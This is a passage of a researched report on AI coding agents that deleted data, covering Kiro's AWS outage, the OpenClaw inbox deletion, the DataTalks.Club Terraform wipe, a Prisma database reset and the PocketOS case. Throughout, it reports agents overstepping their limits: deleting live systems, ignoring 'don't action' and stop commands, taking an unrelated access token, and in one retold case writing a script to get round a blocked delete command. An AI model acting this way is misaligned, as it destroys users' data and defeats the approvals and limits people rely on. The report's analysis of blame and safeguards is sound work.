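This is also the least well-supported of the three cases. Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The Reddit post is gone, probably because it included a photograph of a screen, according to InternetUA. The account is still plausible, because the published figures add up and a script that follows junctions would do this kind of damage.

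### Who chose the settings

People who blame the user usually point to the approval settings. They argue that anyone who turns off the approval prompts has accepted the risk and can't complain about the result.

This argument is strongest against Tassos, who enabled Turbo mode himself, according to Techlomedia. With prompts on, he would have seen the command before it ran. Someone who knows Windows would probably have noticed that it pointed to the top of the drive, but Tassos, a photographer, might not have. Most of the testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command even when prompted, so a prompt would have given him only a chance to save his files.

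Google also chose the name "Turbo", which describes the agent's speed but not the risk. Claude Code has a comparable option called `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. When tamnd posted *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* on Hacker News in December 2025, one commenter remarked that this option "does exactly what it says". It's fairer to blame a user who ignored a name like that than one who switched on Turbo. A clear warning would strengthen the case against Tassos, but the reports about him don't record what warning Antigravity showed when he enabled the mode.

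Some users may never have chosen to let the agent run commands automatically. *CRITICAL BUG* says that Antigravity's default configuration allowed it. If that is right, Google had accepted the risk on the user's behalf. Similarly, Claude Code now uses an automated check by default on several plans. A user who leaves it on hasn't waived a safeguard, and when the check misses a dangerous command, the failure is at least partly Anthropic's.

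A clear warning may not settle who is to blame. On OpenAI's forum, people in the thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* described losing files outside the folder they were working on, and one put the loss at 700 gigabytes. A contributor conceded that OpenAI could point to its warning and say "we told you", but argued that this "does not make the design safe" and that a developer agent should be built to handle the risk of deleting hundreds of gigabytes.

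Approval settings combine two permissions that a vendor could keep separate, one to work without stopping to ask and another to reach files outside the project. Tassos wanted the first for a photo-sorting app. The app didn't need an agent that could erase a whole drive, and Google could have let Turbo mode run freely inside the project folder while blocking deletions elsewhere. By turning the mode on, he accepted some risk to the app, but it is much harder to argue that he accepted the same risk for every photograph he had stored on the drive.

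Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files commands can reach, but Antipov points out that it doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, an add-on for running Linux programs. A Windows user without WSL2 would lack this protection even if he were as careful as his critics wanted.

The settings matter less in the other two cases. Gupta would have seen harmless-looking commands. The developer with the mirror would have seen a request to run a script, and one approval would have allowed all 55,550 deletions. To see the danger, he would have had to read the code and realise that it followed junctions.

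### What the vendors told their customers

In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a customer known as Saw_Moe blamed Anthropic's Claude, which he was running in Google's Antigravity, a tool that supports models from other companies. The agent had tried to delete one conflicting folder and had removed the whole directory of his web app. Google's representative did not blame Anthropic, but apologised "for the inconvenience", passed the problem to internal teams for investigation and recommended filing a bug report through Antigravity. An investigation could not restore the week's work, which existed only on his computer.

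Anthropic's position on the 48,000 files is unknown. Antipov's article appeared within days of the post, and InternetUA's appeared three days after Antipov's. Neither mentions a response from the company. The reports on the three main cases also don't mention a refund, or a product change that the vendor linked to the loss.

Masad had admitted fault to Lemkin and promised him a refund. Publicity can't fully explain the difference, because the international technology press covered Tassos's loss too. Replit also had an easier admission to make, because it could name one flaw, the shared database, and announce a fix that was nearly ready. Google would have had to admit that its agent could delete anything its user could, which was true of most coding agents and was part of what made them useful.

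## The Kiro outage at Amazon Web Services: the company calls it user error

In December 2025, Kiro, an AI coding agent working with its user's permissions, took down a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. Amazon launched Kiro in July 2025 and sells it by monthly subscription, but the users in this case were its own engineers. Amazon was the tool vendor, the infrastructure provider and the users' employer. It made little difference to AWS customers which of these had failed, since all three were Amazon. But Amazon also had a product to defend, and it blamed the user when the outage became public two months later.

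### Thirteen hours in mainland China

The Financial Times first reported the story on 19 February 2026, citing four people familiar with the outage. According to GeekWire's summary of their account, engineers let Kiro make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. The agent decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

An environment here is everything a service runs on, including its servers, software and settings. Engineers often delete a faulty environment and build a new one from stored instructions. This is a normal repair on a test system, but if the system is live, customers can't use the service until the replacement works.

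Amazon later identified the service as AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending on AWS. Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh reported for Reuters that the outage affected one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. AWS has 39 regions, or groups of data centres, worldwide. Amazon said that the outage didn't affect its computing, storage or database services, and that no customers had contacted it about the outage. None of the reports mentions lost data. Some customers in China couldn't look up their spending for about half a day, which is much less serious than losing a hard drive full of photographs. But the people using Kiro were engineers at one of the world's largest cloud companies, so inexperience is a poor explanation for the outage.

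It isn't clear what Kiro had been asked to do. The flyingpenguin blog post *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* describes the task as fixing a bug in Cost Explorer, but the news reports mention only "certain changes".

According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, Kiro normally needed two people to approve a change. This time it was working with an engineer who had broader permissions than lower-ranking employees. AWS treated the agent as an extension of the engineer, so it had the same permissions and could make the change without approval. If that is right, whether a deletion needed a second person depended on whose account the agent was using.

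Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident. It involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI coding tools, according to The Decoder. An early Reuters report, carried by The Standard, puts both incidents in December, but other summaries say only that they happened in recent months. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without human intervention.

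### What Amazon disputes

Amazon published a rebuttal on 20 February that attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company had already told the Financial Times much the same thing. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes those earlier replies, in which Amazon called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved" and said that the employee had "broader permissions than expected".

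| The Financial Times's account | Amazon's answer | Do they disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| An AWS system that customers use went down in December | It was Cost Explorer, in one region | No |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | It was "brief" | On the description; Amazon gave no other figure |
| Engineers had let Kiro make changes | AI tools were involved, by coincidence | No |
| Kiro deleted and recreated the environment | None | Unknown |
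| Kiro had the permissions of an engineer with broad access | The employee had broader permissions than expected | No |
| Amazon's AI tool caused the outage | User error caused it | Yes |
| An AI tool was involved in a second incident | No second event affected AWS | On where it happened |

Amazon's dispute with the Financial Times over the second incident is about whether it affected AWS. The newspaper had reported that Amazon acknowledged the incident but said it didn't affect a "customer-facing AWS service". Amazon's rebuttal called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and an AWS spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had taken place elsewhere within Amazon.

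Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*. The evidence for it is therefore what anonymous employees told one newspaper, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* describes it only as reported. The deletion probably did happen, because Amazon was publicly listing the newspaper's mistakes, and a false story about its agent deleting a live system would have been the most damaging one. Amazon posted an internal postmortem, according to The Decoder, but the public hasn't seen it.

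The main dispute is about which cause is to blame. The flyingpenguin post accuses Amazon of "blame displacement" and argues that the rebuttal confirms the newspaper's story. This goes a little too far, because Amazon admitted that Kiro was involved but denied that it was the cause.

### Could any tool have done it?

Amazon's main argument was that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. As with an access token, AWS checks what the role allows, not whether a person or an agent issued the command.

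Amazon is right about this. An engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. A narrower role would have prevented the outage without any improvement in the AI, because AWS would have refused the command. Kyler Middleton, the Veradigm engineer who also commented on Replit, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production, "AI or not", without peer review. Her comment supports Amazon's diagnosis, but it also puts the responsibility on AWS, which decides how much access its engineers have.

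However, the role only explains why the deletion was possible. An engineer might hold such a role for years and never delete a live system. A person who deletes an environment by hand has decided to do it. If a script does the deleting, a person has usually written that step into it, and a colleague can read the script before anyone runs it. By the employees' account, the engineers here asked for changes and the agent came up with the deletion. Gizmodo makes this point when it agrees that a person could have made the same error but adds that "they didn't".

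People also delete production systems by mistake, so a single outage can't show that Kiro is more dangerous than an engineer. That would require comparing how often each makes a destructive mistake when doing similar work with the same permissions, and Amazon hasn't published such a comparison. Amazon's claim that any tool could have caused the outage is true, but it would still be true if agents made this mistake a hundred times as often as people.

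Whether the AI's involvement was a coincidence depends on whether Kiro issued the deletion command that took the service down. Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked how many did. With that much use, AI tools will be present at many outages they didn't cause. "Coincidence" would be a fair description if Kiro had merely been open on the engineer's screen when something else failed.

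Amazon doesn't always blame people for its outages. It blamed a bug in its automation software for a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and many other services, according to Engadget. A bug is a specific mistake that programmers can find and correct, but an agent that chooses a drastic repair from the actions available to it may have no such mistake in it. The access settings in the Kiro case did, which may be partly why Amazon focused on them in its explanation.

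### Which user, and which error

Amazon hasn't identified the person who made the error. If the employee's permissions were "broader than expected", the mistake may have been an administrator's, because administrators in large companies usually decide what a role allows. The engineer who ran Kiro may not have configured anything. In that case, "user error" would describe a mistake in how AWS managed access, and the engineer could be blamed for it, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

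AWS also said that Kiro "requests authorization before taking any action" by default and that users configure which actions it can take, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. But a role with overly broad permissions doesn't turn off those requests. If the engineers' copy of Kiro worked as AWS described, someone had either allowed the agent to act without asking or approved the deletion.

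Who was at fault depends on how the command to delete a live environment got past the approval prompt, which Amazon hasn't explained. If an engineer read the request and approved it, that was a clear error, and Amazon's description of the outage as user error would be fair. If the engineer had switched the prompts off for convenience, the case would resemble that of Tassos, who lost his drive in Turbo mode. If AWS had set up Kiro to run unattended for people with broad access, the error was the company's. Amazon told the Financial Times that this was "not an AI autonomy issue", but that is hard to accept without an explanation.

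Amazon had a commercial reason to prefer the user-negligence account. Replit, by contrast, had admitted that its product was at fault and announced a repair. By blaming access settings, Amazon could tell Kiro's customers that the product was sound and that they should check their own permissions. The advice is good, but the outage is evidence that it is hard to follow. If engineers at the company that makes both Kiro and AWS's access controls failed to configure them safely together, customers with less expertise probably will too.

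### Peer review and read-only access

Amazon said it had added "numerous safeguards" after the outage but named only one, mandatory peer review for production access. This could mean that a second person must approve who gets access, which would fit Amazon's explanation because a reviewer might notice a role that is too broad. Or it could mean that a second person must approve each change to a live system. The reviewer would then be checking the decision to delete, which Amazon's explanation leaves out.

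Either rule would apply equally to people and agents, so Amazon could adopt it without conceding that AI caused the outage. If Gizmodo's account is right and Kiro already needed two approvals in most cases, the new rule may only have removed the exception for engineers with broad access. Amazon hasn't announced that agents now get fewer permissions than the engineers who run them.

Peer review also depends on people doing it. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers in which 96% didn't trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. SonarSource, which ran the survey, sells a tool for checking code. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an anonymous Amazon engineer as saying that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight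 Is Failing* (Hembree, 2026), an article on a local news site, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers human approval unreliable because people are inconsistent. A colleague who reviews a few production changes a week may do better than the testers in Anthropic's study of approval prompts, but could still miss a mistake.

Narrower permissions work even when no one is paying attention, and one of Kiro's own teams later relied on them. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms on the systems behind Kiro. It can read the team's AWS accounts but can't change them. Reading accounted for 96.9% of the agent's requests to its tools, and the team can require approval for the rest. When an alarm went off at 2:33 one Sunday morning, the agent posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left the engineer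 on call to decide what to do.

An agent with this access to Cost Explorer could have concluded that the environment needed replacing but couldn't have deleted it. The design follows from Amazon's diagnosis that the permissions were too broad. It fits less well with the claim that an agent is like any other developer tool, because the team limited its agent more tightly than an agent with an engineer's judgment would need.

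### The shopping site in March 2026

Within weeks, Amazon blamed user error again, this time for problems on its shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the site had four high-severity incidents in one week. During one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Amazon initially attributed an outage with these symptoms to "a software code deployment", according to *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026).

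Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology, reviewed the failures at a weekly meeting on 10 March. A document for the meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back months. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. The newspaper also reported a new rule requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues.

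Amazon responded with another public correction, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. It said the incident with AI tools happened after an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki". It also said that AWS wasn't involved and that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Amazon added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its own first claims.

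"User error" describes this incident better than it describes the Kiro outage. The engineer acted on bad advice from the AI, so its mistake reached the live system only through a person. Amazon also accepted some fault, saying its systems had allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have".

The deleted reference is limited evidence against Amazon, because a colleague may have removed it for misstating the cause. Treadwell's own note is stronger evidence. According to CNBC's reporting, which Roytburg relays, he wrote that safeguards for generative AI weren't yet fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. Amazon's management evidently saw some risk in AI-assisted changes, even if those changes had caused few of that week's problems.

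Amazon tightened its approval rules, according to NDTV, which cites internal documents obtained by Business Insider. Treadwell announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 systems that directly affect shoppers. Engineers working on them had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it. This may be compatible with Amazon's denial, which concerned requirements for engineers who use AI, because the new rules covered every change to these systems. Such rules are also easier to enforce, since nobody has to establish how much of a change came from an AI tool. However, the newspaper described the reported sign-off by senior engineers as a rule for AI-assisted changes, and Amazon says no such rule exists.

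Amazon has since become more cautious about measuring how much its engineers use AI. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces a memo to software engineers that the company published in October 2026. The memo calls measures such as the adoption of AI tools "deeply flawed" and warns that they can do harm when teams treat them as targets, though the harms it mentions are higher costs and more complicated software. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the new guidelines emphasise results for customers over the amount of AI engineers use. The memo still urges engineers who haven't adopted AI to do so as soon as possible.

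## An inbox, two databases and a television season: the user's own set-up in question

Amazon blamed a user it never named. In early 2026, two people publicly blamed themselves after their agents deleted data. Summer Yue lost emails from her inbox in February, and a few days later Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind his online courses. In two later cases, most of the blame came from other people. An agent emptied a developer's live database in July, and in October a Swedish newspaper reported that another had erased a finished season of a television show, though the broadcaster later said no AI was involved.

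### Yue's inbox

Yue was the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, working on making AI systems do what people intend. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, the open-source framework that Shapira and colleagues spent two weeks trying to break. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. When she connected her main inbox, the agent deleted more than 200 emails without asking. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it.

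A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and each email the agent reads makes its prompt longer. When the prompt nears that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary, which leaves out some details. This step is called compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*, Yue said the agent had lost her instruction during compaction. From then on, the model had a prompt about tidying an inbox, without the instruction to wait. The test inbox had apparently been too small to trigger compaction.

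Lemkin's Replit agent still had its instructions when it broke them, whereas Yue's agent, if she is right, had lost the key instruction. Both that instruction and Lemkin's code freeze were only text, with nothing in the program to enforce them.

Compaction accounts for the first deletion, but not for the agent's failure to stop when Yue told it to. She sent those commands after the deletions had begun, so they should have been among the newest messages in the conversation. The agent may not have read new messages until it finished its current job, but none of the published accounts settles this. For a tool that can delete email, an unreliable stop command is arguably a more serious fault than an incomplete summary.

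Yue's post about the incident drew nearly 10 million views. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that one person on X, noting that she was a safety and alignment specialist, asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails or had made a rookie mistake. "Rookie mistake tbh," she replied. She said that weeks of success with her "toy inbox" had made her overconfident. 404 Media also put the fault on her in its headline, *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*.

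Responsibility is less clear in the incident databases. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), whose text is AI-generated, calls the deletion a malfunction in which the agent ignored Yue's commands. The AI Incident Database lists her as both the person harmed and the deployer, its term for whoever puts an AI system to use. It says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails. The press reports say it succeeded, but they don't mention whether she got the emails back.

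"Rookie mistake" seems too harsh. Yue had first tried the agent on something unimportant and told it to wait for approval, as careful users are advised to do. Her test missed the problem because the test inbox was too small to make the agent lose her instruction. An alignment director can be expected to know that context windows are limited, but most people who want help with their email can't. OpenClaw's website opened with the promise "Clears your inbox". The tool's creator, Peter Steinberger, had acknowledged that it was unfinished, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. His warning makes it harder to complain about bugs in general, but it would have helped Yue more if he had said that a long inbox could erase her instructions.

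At a trade fair in Barcelona, Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, drew a different lesson from Yue's loss, asking how companies could test agents rigorously enough for people to delegate to them. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that she uses "accountability laundering" to describe companies excusing themselves by saying the algorithm did it. She wants audits that trace what went wrong at each step and who was responsible. She was talking about the industry in general, but she was the most prominent person to treat Yue's loss as a question for companies.

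### Terraform's missing record

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data engineering and machine learning. On 26 February he was using Claude Code to move a new website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He described what happened in a postmortem, alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and later in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

He managed his AWS systems with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to written descriptions. Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. "terraform plan" compares the descriptions with what exists and lists the changes needed, and "terraform apply" makes those changes. "terraform destroy" deletes every resource listed in the state file, so it can be harmless or disastrous depending on which state file is in the folder.

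Grigorev added the new site to the Terraform project that already ran his course platform so that the two could share a network, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it. He had also just changed laptops, and the state file was still on the old one, although he assumed it was in online storage. Without that file, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as if it weren't there and planned to create about a hundred resources, when he expected five or six. He had switched off Claude Code's permission checks, so the agent was already creating them when he saw the number, and he stopped it partway.

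So far the missing record had only led to some duplicate resources. Grigorev told the agent to delete those, leave production alone and show him the list first. Meanwhile, he copied an archive of the Terraform folder, including the original state file, from his old laptop and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", which it said would be "cleaner and simpler" than deleting resources individually.

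That command used the old state file and removed the course platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. With the newer state file, the command would probably have removed only the duplicates.

The small set-up mistake on a new laptop that Fortune (2026) gives as the root cause only partly explains the deletion. The missing record made a clean-up necessary, but production became the target when the record was restored.

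Grigorev's two accounts differ slightly on his approval. In the postmortem, the agent announced the command and he let it continue, while in the interview, it asked him and he agreed. In both, he thought he was deleting duplicates. The postmortem's timeline mentions a Terraform "auto-approve" command. Terraform normally lists what it is about to destroy and waits for the user to type "yes", but the auto-approve option skips that confirmation. Grigorev teaches Terraform, so he might well have stopped the command if he had seen his course database on the list.

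Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS took a snapshot of the database at 2 a.m. every day. But the snapshots were gone too. He hadn't known that AWS deletes a managed database's automatic backups along with the database. He paid for a higher level of support, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in about 40 minutes. Support staff could see a snapshot that he couldn't, and they restored it 24 hours after the deletion. The restored table that held course answers had 1,943,200 rows.

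### What Grigorev changed

"This incident was my fault," he wrote in the postmortem. He said he had relied too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested, and had made the database too easy to delete. His safeguards correspond closely to those faults.

| Weakness | Safeguard in the postmortem |
|---|---|
| The state file was on one laptop | He moved it to Amazon's online storage |
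| The agent ran Terraform unchecked | He reviews every plan and runs the commands himself |
| One command could delete the database | He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS |
| The snapshots disappeared with the database | He keeps further backups outside Terraform, with older versions saved |
| He hadn't tested a full restore | A nightly job builds a database from the latest backup and checks that it answers a query |

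Most of these measures work even if Grigorev is tired or distracted. He acknowledged that someone could still switch off deletion protection with a command, but that takes a deliberate extra step. By the time of the interview, he had also given the new site its own Terraform project.

He did not adopt the safeguard he considered strongest, which was to keep the agent away from production altogether. In the interview he retold a story in which OpenAI's Codex wrote a script to do the same thing as a delete command that a rule had blocked. He concluded that blocking commands wasn't enough and that serious projects should isolate the agent completely. But he kept one AWS account for everything because separate accounts seemed like too much work for one person. He also said he was probably still overconfident about Terraform.

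Grigorev's announcement on X gave a different impression from the postmortem. In the text that deepakness reproduces in *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, it began "Claude Code wiped our production database" and mentioned no mistake of his own. The wording may just have been a way to get people to read the longer post, which the announcement advertised. In the interview he said plainly that he didn't blame Claude.

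He said that if he had been working by hand, he wouldn't have unpacked the production state file into the working folder and then run "destroy", because he knew what that would do. He meant this as criticism of himself for mentioning the archive too early, but it is also the best argument against the agent, which made a mistake that a person with his knowledge would have avoided. The agent had put the old state file in the folder itself, and he had told it not to touch production.

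Other people mostly agreed with Grigorev that he was at fault. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* blames "improper supervision". On Hacker News, where dsr12 posted *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS*, one commenter said that Terraform has two steps so that the plan can be checked before it is applied, whoever types the command. That criticism is fair for the first half of the evening, when the plan he failed to read led only to duplicates, a mistake he caught himself. It doesn't apply to the swapped state file, which did the damage.

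An experiment gives some idea of how much the set-up and the agent each contribute to such losses. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, rebuilt reported incidents as offline simulations. They ran current models in each simulation and in a matched version without the hazard blamed for the incident. They class the DataTalks.Club deletion as a "wrong target" incident. In ten replications of that type, five models caused harm in 17% to 21% of runs when the hazard was present, and never when it was absent. The hazard was necessary for the harm, but the agents avoided causing harm in roughly four out of five runs where it was present. These are averages, and some of the rebuilt incidents probably went wrong much more often than others. The results still fit shared fault better than they fit Grigorev's account, since he created the hazard and the agent failed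 to notice it.

### A live database used as scratch space

On 30 July 2026, Antipov reported for the Russian site SecurityLab on another loss, which a developer had described on Reddit. The developer was using Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, in a mode called Ultracode to rework a personal website that compared software tools. The model had direct access to the site's live database, hosted on Supabase, and permission to run commands and fix problems by itself.

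The agent was using Prisma, a tool that keeps a database's tables consistent with the code. Developers save each change to the tables as a file called a migration. To work out what structure a set of migrations produces, Prisma can replay them in a "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent ran "prisma migrate diff", a command for comparing structures, and gave the live database's address as the shadow database's. Prisma therefore emptied the live database and began rebuilding its tables from an out-of-date set of migrations.

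The reset affected all 22 tables and removed users, reviews, likes and almost 130 entries about tools. The tables for blog posts and access keys disappeared entirely because the old migrations didn't include them. The destruction took about ten minutes. The agent then told the developer that the database was destroyed and that it was at fault. Backups and copies elsewhere saved much of the information, but the developer still had to rebuild the site and fill in what was missing. Antipov doesn't explain why the backups were incomplete.

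The title of the Reddit post attributed the wipe to Opus 5. Antipov's article doesn't make clear whether the developer also accepted some of the blame. Antipov blamed both the model's mistake and the access the developer had given it without isolation, a restricted role or manual confirmation.

Isolation or read-only access would have prevented the loss. A confirmation prompt would have been a weaker safeguard, because most commands called "diff" only compare things and change nothing. To refuse this one, the developer would have had to know what Prisma does to a shadow database and notice that the address belonged to the live site.

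Prisma's design therefore deserves attention too. In a post on stopping agents from deleting databases, Prisma complains that they "often don't respect warnings" but admits that its error messages told them which option would bypass the warning. In another case, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables because a settings file pointed to production, and "nothing in the tool knew or checked". Prisma has since stopped offering to reset databases in some situations. That wouldn't have helped in July, because the comparison normally empties the shadow database, which is supposed to be disposable, but checking that database for existing data first might have helped.

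### A season of The Challenge Sverige

On 14 October 2026 the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the entire second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a physical competition between reality-television celebrities. The premiere was about five weeks away. Unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server that held the finished episodes. They didn't name a product. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

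TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, soon said that the cause wasn't an "AI agent that acted independently" but the "human factor". Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, pointed out that this didn't rule out AI involvement. He was right to be suspicious of the wording, which would also fit Grigorev's loss, where an agent was involved but hadn't acted independently. But on 19 October, Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that an investigation by TV4 had found that human error caused the deletion and no AI was involved.

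TV4's version is probably correct. The evidence behind it isn't public, and a broadcaster might prefer not to be associated with a runaway agent. But TV4's explanation is unflattering to its production company, and the only evidence against it comes from anonymous sources. Wang and colleagues also side with TV4. They checked 253 incident reports against the most detailed source they could find for each, and this report was one of only two that the sources contradicted.

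The story about the agent spread quickly anyway. The show's host, Ahmed Berhan, joked to Aftonbladet that he had always known AI would be the death of him. On the first day, Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) described the claims as disputed. A day later, in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*, Prada (2026) gave TV4's explanation of human error in the subheading but wrote in the article itself that an AI agent had deleted the season.

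Lindqvist said the "big problem" was that the production company's backup hadn't worked, though she didn't explain why. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, and TV4 moved the premiere to 2027. A working backup would have prevented the delay, whether a person or an agent deleted the data.

This was the reverse of Elish's moral crumple zone, because people first blamed a machine that probably wasn't involved. By October 2026 readers had heard about enough real deletions by agents to find another one believable. A company that loses data through its own carelessness could therefore blame an agent, although nothing suggests that Mastiff did. C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* reports that the broadcaster instead attributed the problem to human error.

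### Accepting fault and being given it

| Loss | The owner's explanation | Other explanations | Reported repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue's emails | Her own mistake | 404 Media blamed Yue; the OECD described a malfunction | None |
| DataTalks.Club | Grigorev's own fault | Tom's Hardware blamed his supervision | Restored data, new backups and limits on the agent |
| The developer's website | The Reddit title named Opus 5 | Antipov blamed the model and the access it had | Partial recovery and a rebuilt site |
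| *The Challenge Sverige* | TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup | Aftonbladet's sources blamed an agent | A new edit from the raw footage |

Yue and Grigorev explained their mistakes in much more detail than anyone who blamed them. Yue said that success with a test inbox had misled her, and Grigorev listed each decision that led to the deletion, including his decision to ignore Claude's advice. Outsiders could not have known most of this. TV4 blamed a human without publicly identifying the person or the mistake. Another production company could learn more from Grigorev's postmortem than from TV4's statement, which shows only that it should check its backups.

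These two could also admit fault relatively safely. Both were established experts describing losses of their own, and Grigorev had his data back before he wrote his postmortem. He still received some mockery. One reader asked whether he would also have written a blog post about erasing a server by hand, while another wanted more honest writing about failure. An employee who had deleted the only copy of an employer's database would risk much more by writing such a post, so public confessions like these probably come mostly from people who have less to lose.

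### Whether self-blame led to better repairs

Grigorev's repairs are the most thorough in these four cases. Blaming himself directed his attention to things he could change. If he had concluded that Claude was the whole problem, he might have switched to another agent and left the state file and backups as they were. But he also owned nearly everything that needed repair and had the skill to fix it. He could have made every change in the table while also holding Anthropic partly responsible.

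Yue, by contrast, could refuse to connect her inbox again or connect it with fewer permissions, but ordinary users can't be expected to rewrite how an agent summarises conversations or responds to a stop command. Her admission led to no reported change in either. Self-blame seems to help with repairs when the person accepting it also controls the faulty part.

The obvious remedy for Yue, keeping the instruction in the prompt after compaction, might not be enough. In experiments, Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule left most of the harm in place. Warnings after each tool output that named the specific danger and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models. When the program required the user's confirmation, the agents caused no harm at all. That result somewhat overstates how well confirmation prompts work, because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked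 for, and the testers in Anthropic's study were far less reliable. Even so, it suggests that OpenClaw needed a control outside the conversation, which only its developers or a technically skilled user could add.

### Questions for the vendors

Several design questions got little attention once the users had accepted fault. Yue's critics discussed her job title more than the stop command that hadn't worked. In the DataTalks.Club case, few people asked why a coding agent would overwrite a state file without flagging it, or skip Terraform's own confirmation before destroying live infrastructure. Anthropic could reasonably answer that Grigorev had switched off the permission checks and ignored Claude's advice, but the published accounts don't record that it had to answer.

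Grigorev's one complaint about a vendor was about AWS. He told Rootly that he didn't know who there had thought it was a good idea to delete backups along with the database. AWS could say that it had carried out a valid request, and it did have a hidden copy that saved his data. But he had to pay for better support before he learned that the copy existed, and a less persistent customer might have given up. He then made his own backups, which protects DataTalks.Club but doesn't warn other AWS customers about the problem.

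As Elish warned, users who take the blame may also be less likely to ask for compensation. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions Yue's emails in proposing insurance that would pay users when an agent breaks a promise. But someone who calls the loss her own rookie mistake may never file a claim. The founder of PocketOS, a software company whose database an agent deleted in April, refused to take the blame alone.

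## PocketOS, April 2026: a dispute among customer, coding tool and cloud host

Jer Crane runs PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and vehicle tracking for car rental firms. On Friday, 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted its production database. The agent was Cursor, an AI coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Railway, a cloud host, stored the data. The next day, in a long post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and found no fault with PocketOS. Leib (2026) reported for ABC News, in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, that the post drew more than 6.8 million views within days.

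### One request on a Friday afternoon

The agent was doing what Crane calls a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, the copy of its service used for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a password or key didn't match what the system expected. A programmer would probably have asked a colleague for the right one, but the agent decided to delete a Railway volume, the storage that holds a database's files. To do that, it needed an access token for Railway's API, the interface programs use to send Railway instructions. It searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task.

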